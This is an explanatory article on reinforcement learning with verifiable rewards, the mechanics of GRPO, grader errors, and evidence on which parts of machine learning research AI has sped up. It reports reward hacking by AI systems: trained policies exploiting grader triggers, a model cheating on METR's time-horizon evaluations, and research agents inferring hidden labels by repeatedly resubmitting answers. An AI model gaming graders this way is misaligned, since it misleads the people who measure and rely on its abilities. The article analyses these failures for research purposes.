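# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and the uneven automation of machine learning research

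## The claim that AI improves fastest where results can be checked

Machine learning research looks for better ways to build AI systems. Since 2025, AI systems have done a growing share of this research themselves, especially the programming. These systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write prose and code. With the right tools, they can also run the code and read the output. They have become very good at writing software and raising scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), but they are worse at deciding which experiments are worth running and which results to trust.

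A popular explanation is that developers can train a model on enormous numbers of programming attempts because a computer can check whether a program works. On this account, models get far less practice at making research decisions because nobody has a comparable check for a good one. Whether this is right matters because a system that can do AI research can in principle build its own successor, and how soon that happens depends partly on whether models remain weak at research decisions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

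### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose a small team that trains language models suspects that repeated passages in the training text harm its models. One cycle of its research looks roughly like this.

1. Choose a question. The team gives repeated text the next month, ahead of a dozen other suspicions. No automatic check exists for this choice.
2. Propose an experiment. Train two small models that differ only in whether their text contains duplicates, then compare their scores. A program can confirm that the plan fits the budget. It can't confirm that the comparison will settle anything.
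3. Write the code. Here automatic checks are plentiful: tests show whether the filter removes duplicates and whether the training program runs.
4. Run it. Monitoring software catches a crash, or a training run that has stopped improving.
5. Interpret the result. The model with the cleaned text comes out half a point ahead. A statistical test can estimate how often chance alone would produce such a gap, but it won't reveal that the filter also threw out the hardest documents. Call this a partial check.
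6. Decide what next: repeat the experiment, try it on a bigger model, or drop it. No automatic check, except whatever the following months bring.

So the checks mostly cover writing and running code, and even there they miss errors, because code can pass every test and still measure the wrong thing.

Research in real laboratories has many more steps than this. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, breaks the work into over sixty tasks in six categories, which the glossary site Envisioning lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. A coarser split is more common. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, classes coding, infrastructure and the supervision of training as "engineering", and choosing experiments, interpreting them and picking the next idea as "research".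 The researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering tasks to be easier to automate than idea generation, before they had much evidence either way.

### Verifier's law

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces an output, a grader gives it a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader can be a person or another model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a program that checks, for example, whether code passes its tests or whether the final number in a math problem matches the answer key.

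In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned the importance of such checks into a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts from the observation that checking a solution can take far less or far more effort than producing it. A sudoku takes a while to solve but only a moment to check. A new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test, and Wei says the same of many scientific hypotheses. Preparation can make checking faster. Reading code for errors is tedious, but a thorough set of test cases makes every later solution to the same problem quick to check.

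Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that any task "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". "Proportional" is loose, since verifiability has no unit and Wei offers a rule of thumb supported by examples, not a measured relationship. He breaks verifiability into five conditions. He thinks they matter because a neural network learns through a long series of small adjustments, and a task that meets the conditions lets developers make many adjustments with plenty of information in each.

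Two tasks from Anthropic's account illustrate the conditions. In the first, a test the company repeats for every new model, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The second is deciding what a team should work on next quarter, the kind of question the company's most senior people face.

| Condition | Speeding up training code | Choosing next quarter's research direction |
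|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes. Less time for the same output is better. | No. Experienced researchers disagree beforehand, and sometimes afterwards too. |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Close enough, if the model is small. | No. The answer takes months. |
| Scalable: many checks can happen at once | Yes, on as many machines as the developer can pay for. | Hardly. A team has the people and computers for a few directions. |
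| Low noise: the verdict tracks real quality | Mostly. Timings wobble, and repeated runs average the wobble out. | No. A good direction can fail through bad luck or bad execution. |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | Yes, by seconds saved. | Barely. Unlike projects share no scale, and the directions nobody took get no score. |

The task in the middle column gets good marks only because the training run is small. Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research ("SWE" means software engineering). Optimizing a full-scale training run is much harder to check, because each check is itself an expensive experiment and some of the changes that save time also slightly alter what the model learns. A job that meets all five conditions on a small run can therefore fail two of them at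 full scale, which is the size that matters commercially.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposes a shorter list than Wei's but adds that a task should be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same place. His other two requirements are that the task allows many attempts and rewards each one automatically. Training code can be reset instantly, but a team can't repeat a quarter to test a different choice. By the time it knows how its choice turned out, its rivals have published, its staff have learned things, and the choice it faced no longer exists.

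### What research judgment is

Research judgment is the ability to choose problems, experiments and next steps well, and to know which results to trust. Researchers often call this "research taste", a phrase they use in a narrow and a broad sense. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (colah, 2021) uses the narrow sense, which is roughly the ability to choose good problems. The broad sense covers every open-ended decision in a project, such as whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug, or when to give up.

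The definition of judgment is broad enough to include some decisions that come fairly close to meeting Wei's conditions and others that meet none of them, so it is sloppy to call judgment as a whole "unverifiable". A researcher who designs a poor experiment may find out within hours or days. But Olah reckons that a real test of a choice of problem often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year.

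Olah suggests that human beginners collect much more feedback, even if it is worse. A student can list ideas and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, or watch for other people trying an idea the student once had. In RL terms, these are quick but noisy graders, and it is unclear how noisy they are. Olah reprints a reply from the researcher Christian Szegedy, who says that most of his best work grew out of ideas that others at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias. The warning is fair, since people whose dismissed ideas really were useless seldom write in to say so.

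There is also some disagreement about which part of judgment is scarce. Of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 15 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Many of them said that models lack creativity. Two said instead that models can already produce ideas by the hundred and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad, which is itself a kind of checking.

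### Why the slow part sets the pace

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 70 go to writing and running code and 30 to judgment. AI makes the 70 days of work ten times faster, so they shrink to 7. The project now takes 37 days, and 100/37 is about 2.7. A tenfold gain on most of the work has made the whole 2.7 times faster. If the code took no time at all, the 30 days would remain, and 100/30 gives a ceiling of about 3.3. In general, when a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was,

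$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and the part that stays slow is the bottleneck. After the tenfold gain, judgment takes 30 of the remaining 37 days. Another tenfold gain in coding would save about 6 days, while halving the time spent on judgment would save 15 and raise the overall speedup to a factor of 4.5. Anthropic reports that as its engineers began to push more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

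The 70/30 split is only an illustration, and real projects depart from it in both directions. Faster coding doesn't shorten the computer time an experiment needs, and computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues. But cheap labor can partly substitute for judgment. While automating small safety projects for Redwood Research, Greenblatt found that he could often make up for an AI's poor choices by having it do the project far more thoroughly, though this meant a lot of low-value work. Anthropic argues more broadly that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the 30 days are partly a habit from when every experiment took someone a week to code, and the ceiling is less fixed than the formula suggests. Work that needs large training runs would benefit least, because wasted experiments there are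 still expensive.

### A pattern, a cause and a forecast

People who say that AI is good at what can be checked may mean any of three things: that AI has improved faster at checkable tasks than at others, that it did so because those tasks are checkable, or that its progress on other tasks will continue to lag. Each of these claims could be true even if the next is false.

The pattern has wide support but is hard to measure. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and have so far been solved. But he adds that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets his first four conditions, and that one which didn't would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves hardly any scores on hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Epoch AI calls the habit of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting". Firsthand reports fill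 part of the gap. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt judged in spring 2026 that models could complete some easily checked programming jobs that would take a person months or years. Greenblatt also judged that the same models had "quite bad" taste and judgment in many domains, which were improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act on their own. This is one close observer's impression of models that have since been superseded.

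Wei and Karpathy both assert that AI improves fastest on checkable tasks because they are checkable. Karpathy says that models have to improve on unverifiable tasks through generalization, in which skills carry over from other kinds of task, or through weaker means such as imitating people. Greenblatt agrees that checks help developers train models but adds that they also help after training, because a model that can test its own work can keep finding and fixing its mistakes for as long as someone pays for the computing. He suspects that this second effect matters a great deal. By his account, the big drop in performance comes when the model can no longer check itself, even on tasks that its developers can still check during training. If he's right, checkability does cause the faster improvement, but RLVR accounts for only part of it.

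The forecast also depends on two assumptions: that skill from checkable tasks won't carry over to judgment, and that nobody will find a usable grader for judgment itself. Few named people commit to both. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence" but doesn't estimate how long it will last. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Anthropic's chief executive on this in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei was very confident about tasks that can be verified, and expected AI to do software engineering from end to end within one or two years. His one "little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned tasks that can't be verified, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objected that so much stress on verification suggested a lack of faith in generalization. Amodei replied that generalization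 was why he was "almost sure", since his company already saw substantial carry-over from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He cited no measurements in the exchange. In the bad case he described, models master everything verifiable and much of that skill carries over, but they never master some of the other tasks.

Greenblatt expects slower progress. At the rate he saw in spring 2026, AI seemed at least several years from matching the taste of the top human experts, though he thought a fast year of pretraining (the earlier stage, in which a model learns by predicting text) might change that quickly. Anthropic calls judgment a human advantage "for now". It concedes that more data and computing power might never produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, but says it doesn't think a stall is likely.

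An anonymous PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues came closest to asserting the forecast outright. The student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, for three reasons. Often nobody can recognize such an idea before it has succeeded. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to rate ideas. And a few research ideas matter enormously while many don't, but machine learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data. This last reason would still apply if a decent grader existed.

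## How training on automatic checks works and where it fails

RLVR is simple in outline, but the details decide which tasks it can improve and what a faulty check does to the model.

### One update, step by step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. GRPO's main idea is to compare each answer with other answers that the same model gave to the same question.

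The model being trained is called the policy. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time.

Suppose the question is a math problem and the policy answers it eight times. A program compares each final number with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two of the eight match. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are):

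$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Here the average is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other groups of eight come out like this:

| Answers that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none pass | 0 |
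| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none fail |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. But when all eight answers fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, however much computing it used. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, note that these groups are common even when the grader is always right. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no success. With 64 answers per question, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, about 53% still will.

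Next comes the change to the policy. Each token inherits the advantage of the answer it belongs to, so the algorithm raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones. It also limits how far one batch of answers can push a token. Write ρ for the token's new probability divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote the answer. For each token, the algorithm tries to increase

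$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Take a token that had a probability of 0.30, and set ε to 0.2. If the token is part of a correct answer, the upward pressure stops once its probability reaches 0.36. If it is part of a wrong one, the downward pressure stops at 0.24. This keeps a few lucky answers from remaking the policy before it has written any new ones. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

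GRPO's predecessor needed a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so training requires far fewer computing resources.

Since all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, training can reinforce a wrong step that happens to lead to the right number, along with everything around it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding outcomes alone does not ensure that a model's written reasoning supports its answer, or that the answer depends on the reasoning. This is a familiar problem in research, where a bad method can produce a good score.

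How quickly the policy improves depends heavily on how often it already succeeds. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed an idealized version of GRPO. With a perfect grader, the share *p* of correct outputs grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{3/2}$$

where η sets the size of the updates. A policy that is right half the time improves about 127 times as fast as one that is right 1% of the time, and a policy that is never right never improves. So a perfect check isn't sufficient for learning. The developer also needs problems of roughly the right difficulty for the policy as it currently is.

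### Early results

*DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a learned reward model (a model that estimates how good an output is), so it wasn't yet RLVR. The name comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which used RLVR as the last stage of training, for skills such as math and following precise instructions. In the largest Tülu 3 model, this stage helped most on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers the grader could check directly, raising the score from 59.9 to 67.3. The average over all benchmarks rose by only about one point, from 79.6 to 80.7, and one coding score fell slightly.

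DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method famous. The company took a base model (one that has been through pretraining but no further training) and applied RL without first showing it any human-written solutions. Fixed rules determined the rewards, based on the output's correctness and format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That is roughly 5.3 million graded answers, too many for people to grade.

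During training, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked earlier steps and switched approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correctness and format.

R1-Zero was also an early example of uneven ability. It had limited ability in writing and open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the company added other kinds of training, including learned reward models for general requests. But it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because it found that more steps might lead the policy to exploit the reward model. The fixed rules used to train R1-Zero kept working for 10,400 steps, though the comparison is loose because the two stages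 had different purposes.

### When the grader is wrong

An automatic check can reject a correct output, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. Programs that compare math answers with a key mostly err by producing false negatives, because the same number can be written in different ways, such as "1/2" and "0.5". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four setups of widely used math checkers. The auditors rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, and the setups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Test suites for code tend to produce false positives instead, since a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to test.

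Let *t* be the probability that a correct output passes, *f* the probability that a wrong one passes, and *p* the share of outputs that are correct. The average reward is then

$$tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

GRPO subtracts the group average, so the constant *f* has no effect on learning and only the gap *t* − *f* remains. If the gap is positive, the policy gets more reward by being right more often. If it is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training makes the policy worse.

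When a problem is hard, even a decent grader can reward mostly wrong outputs. Suppose the policy is right 1% of the time, and the grader passes 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are correct, and 90 of those pass. Of the 9,900 wrong outputs, 495 pass. The grader therefore rewards 585 outputs, and only about 15% of them are correct.

Training can still work because, in a large group, a correct output would have an average advantage of about +3.6, and a wrong one an average slightly below zero. Most rewarded outputs are wrong, but each kind of wrong output is rewarded only 5% of the time, so over many groups its failures outweigh its passes. This holds only if the checker's errors are random, so that no kind of wrong output passes more often than another.

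Rad and colleagues predict that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, provided that *t* − *f* is positive. When they trained a small model on Python problems with corrupted rewards, it stopped improving and began to get worse at about the point where *t* − *f* crossed zero. Other experiments that Gupta and Joshi collected are broadly consistent with this prediction. In one, a Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a math benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were flipped, which the theory doesn't predict. And even when noise only slows learning, the model usually ends up worse if the amount of training is fixed.

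A developer who knows the error rates can partly correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections, based on separate rates for false positives and false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that one of these corrections failed in a later test, even with the true error rates supplied. The answer keys in that test were wrong in ways that matched the model's own typical mistakes, and a single error rate doesn't show which wrong answers pass.

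### Errors that the policy learns to trigger

Now suppose that the 495 wrong outputs that passed all contain a certain phrase, and the grader accepts any output that contains it. Outputs with the phrase earn a reward every time, so the model produces more of them after the next round of training, and the false positive rate climbs from 5% toward 100%. Earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. It requires no intent to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well.

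Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to an otherwise perfect grader. They trained two small models to add and subtract long decimals. With a clean grader, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors mostly delayed this improvement, as did systematic false negatives, even extreme ones. When the grader rejected every answer written in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic.

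Systematic false positives did lasting damage. In one version, the grader accepted answers that were close but wrong. By about step 50, nearly every answer was earning a reward. A group of answers that all pass provides no training signal, so learning stalled well short of the result with an error-free grader. In another, the grader accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving. When the word was "python", they began to write code-like text followed by a made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

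Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using the average true advantage of outputs containing the trigger, meaning the advantage those outputs would have under a perfect grader. If it is positive, the grader is rewarding a trigger that tends to accompany correct work, and the policy levels off. If it is negative, the grader is rewarding a trigger that accompanies mistakes. Performance then collapses if the trigger is already common, but a rare trigger tends to die out before it can do harm.

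A grader's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to the damage its errors will do. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues cut the range of wrongly accepted answers in half, leaving only the errors on one side of the true value. The grader made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the rewards pushed them steadily in one direction. Using a perfect grader on one training step in ten prevented most of the stalling, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two.

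These errors were artificial, and ordinary ones can be much milder. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, using the original tests (about three per task) in some runs and a replacement suite (about 105 per task) in others. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and close to half of the rewarded false positives were genuinely broken code. But on new tasks, the models trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained on the replacement suite.

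The reason seems to be that the models never learned to exploit gaps in the checks. The share of false positives reached its usual level at the start of training and didn't grow, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. These looked like ordinary attempts at the task that happened to pass. Zhang limits the claim to the scale tested, which was 400 training steps on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), small by current standards. Larger models may behave differently, because a policy can learn to exploit a gap only if it sometimes produces an output that passes because of it, and more capable models can produce more kinds of output. Most of the other evidence also covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used anything above 32 billion parameters.

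### Two cases from widely used tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. A model's fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

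The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, where one would expect broken tests. It comes to about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark, though the rest may also have flaws. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Most of these errors withhold rewards, so a policy can't easily exploit them. But they are systematic, and the same correct fix fails every time. If a developer trained on such a problem, most groups of answers would fail entirely and teach the policy nothing. A policy that already knew what the tests require could still pass, so training could reward memory over skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model's reasoning drew on the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of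 some problems or solutions.

The same benchmark's tests also accept some wrong patches. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, for 28.5% of the problems sampled, an automated search found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, ran into the more dangerous kind of error in June. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. On this test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The rate of detected cheating was higher than for any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

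| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement, and it says that anything near 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the highest figure was almost certainly misleading.

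METR observed this behavior in an evaluation, where the model was no longer earning rewards. The behavior is consistent with training that rewarded similar shortcuts, but METR didn't test that explanation, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

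Training experiments give some idea of when policies learn to hack their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe work in which policies could tamper with their own graders. Hacking developed most easily when rewards for honest solutions were scarce, as they usually are on hard problems. A policy can also pick up hacking from examples it imitates before RL. In one study, experimenters first trained six models to imitate example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking, and two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of RL. Of eight models that skipped this imitation stage, two also learned to hack.

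Developers can sometimes repair graders without hurting honest performance. In one case reported by Gupta and Joshi, tightening the graders for a set of tool-use tasks did this while cutting successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%. But only seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defense against exploitable errors during RL, and each of those covered a single task or a few models. A much more accurate grader may also improve the trained policy only slightly. One grader classified answers far better than a standard math checker but improved the policy by just 0.8 points.

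### New ability or better aim

Even with a perfect grader, it is unclear what RLVR adds to a model. It might teach the model to solve problems that were beyond it, or it might make the model produce more reliably what it could already produce now and then. Researchers usually study this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

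$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Pass@k with a large *k* shows whether a solution is within the model's reach at all.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. On a benchmark with two problems, a base model that solves each one 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of over 99%. If the model solves one problem 90% of the time after RL and never solves the other, its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@100 drops to 50%.

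Yue and colleagues started the dispute in 2025 by reporting a similar result for real models. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes it, standard RLVR often improved pass@1 but didn't extend the range of problems the base model could solve with many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. On this view, RL makes good answers more frequent by concentrating the policy on a few of the paths it already had, so the policy loses some diversity.

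The mathematics of GRPO gives this view some support. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a policy with no chance of producing a correct answer never gains one, because it has no successes to reinforce. When several kinds of correct answer compete, the one most common at the start crowds out the others. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can't reliably take a model beyond what it could already sample.

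Gupta and Joshi report that training a Qwen math model on random rewards raised its score on a math benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about math, so whatever improved must already have been in the model. But the gains mostly did not appear in other model families, and they largely disappeared on a newer competition. One proposed explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for over half of them, while a Llama model could do so for under 4%. The cause is still disputed, but any result on either side that depends on this model and benchmark is now suspect.

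The replies to Yue and colleagues accept that a policy can't learn from successes it never has, but deny that this keeps it near its starting point. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can improve small subtasks that the model already solves sometimes, and that together these produce solutions to complex problems that the base model lacked. As a rough illustration, suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will get all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts, so the problem will look impossible in any realistic test. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* also argues that RL can go beyond the base model, provided that training follows a curriculum, or deliberate order of tasks. It adds that ordinary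 RLVR has trouble doing this because the policy never earns a reward on the problems that most require new methods.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as already present in the base model. The formula treats a solution as "already there" even if the base model would find it only once in 170,000 attempts, which is too rare to be of practical use. How often real training produces this kind of build-up is an unsettled empirical question. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes it as debated and cites work on both sides. Its subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make", though the paper studies only one RL-trained model, on hard competition problems.

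For research judgment, "sharpening" may be more useful than the word suggests. A high pass@100 is useful when a program can pick the one good answer out of a hundred. Without such a program, the user has to find the good answer, and two of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues saw this difficulty in research ideas. A model that got its first suggestion right more often would help, even if it never produced an idea that its base model couldn't have produced. But to train it that way with RL, a developer would still need a grader for the suggestions.

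## Which parts of machine learning research have sped up

Since 2025, AI has become much better at research tasks that come with a score. The gains look smaller when a model has to decide what is worth trying or what a result means, and the measurements there are much less reliable. Many of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models they measure and choose which internal results to publish.

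### Work with a fixed score

Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

The figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup of real training. The human figure is only the time needed to reach a modest target, and someone who kept working for a week would presumably get further. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all did the same task.

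A broader test comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project published by Anthropic. They gave AI agents (models that plan and carry out many steps with little supervision) an open problem in AI safety, which was to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The weak "teacher" had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong "student" had 4 billion. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

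$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score if trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chat replies, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

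The agents did well on the task, but the comparison with people favors the agents. The two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would also put in only 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had.

It's also unclear how useful the agents' discoveries are elsewhere. Their best method worked on separate math and coding datasets, but a second one worked on math and failed on code. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 on small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. This shows that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a gain on a larger one, but it's weak evidence that such ideas can't transfer, because they tried only one method and suspect they adapted it badly.

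The agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so an agent could flip its answer on a single test example, resubmit, and learn the correct label from whether the score rose. On the coding dataset, agents wrote and ran their own tests, which gave them the labels without the weak teacher. The agents were reward hacking while doing research, and they did so without any further training. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

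Besides the scoring rule, people picked the problem, built the datasets and gave each agent a different rough direction to start from. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few methods, made slower progress and finished with a lower score. Because of this, Wen and colleagues think it's debatable whether researchers need good taste or only diversity, if good taste just means picking directions that end up scoring well. It's plausible that diversity is enough for this problem, where a training run takes less than two hours and a bad idea wastes little time. Relying on diversity alone would be expensive if a training run took months.

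### Fixing known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier work, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their findings. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

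The scoring was more careful than in the earlier project. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score on each was the fraction of the gap they closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, rather than the 40% an arithmetic mean would give. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

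The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also helped models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized against only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize, so the success depended on people assembling several good tests.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in the field and had up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people had one attempt each, while the agents could see their scores and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods were scored with some random error, the highest score would probably be more than two and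 a half standard deviations of that error above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and decline to call this a direct comparison. They see the results as evidence for a division of labor in which people build the tests, agents search, and people refine what the agents find.

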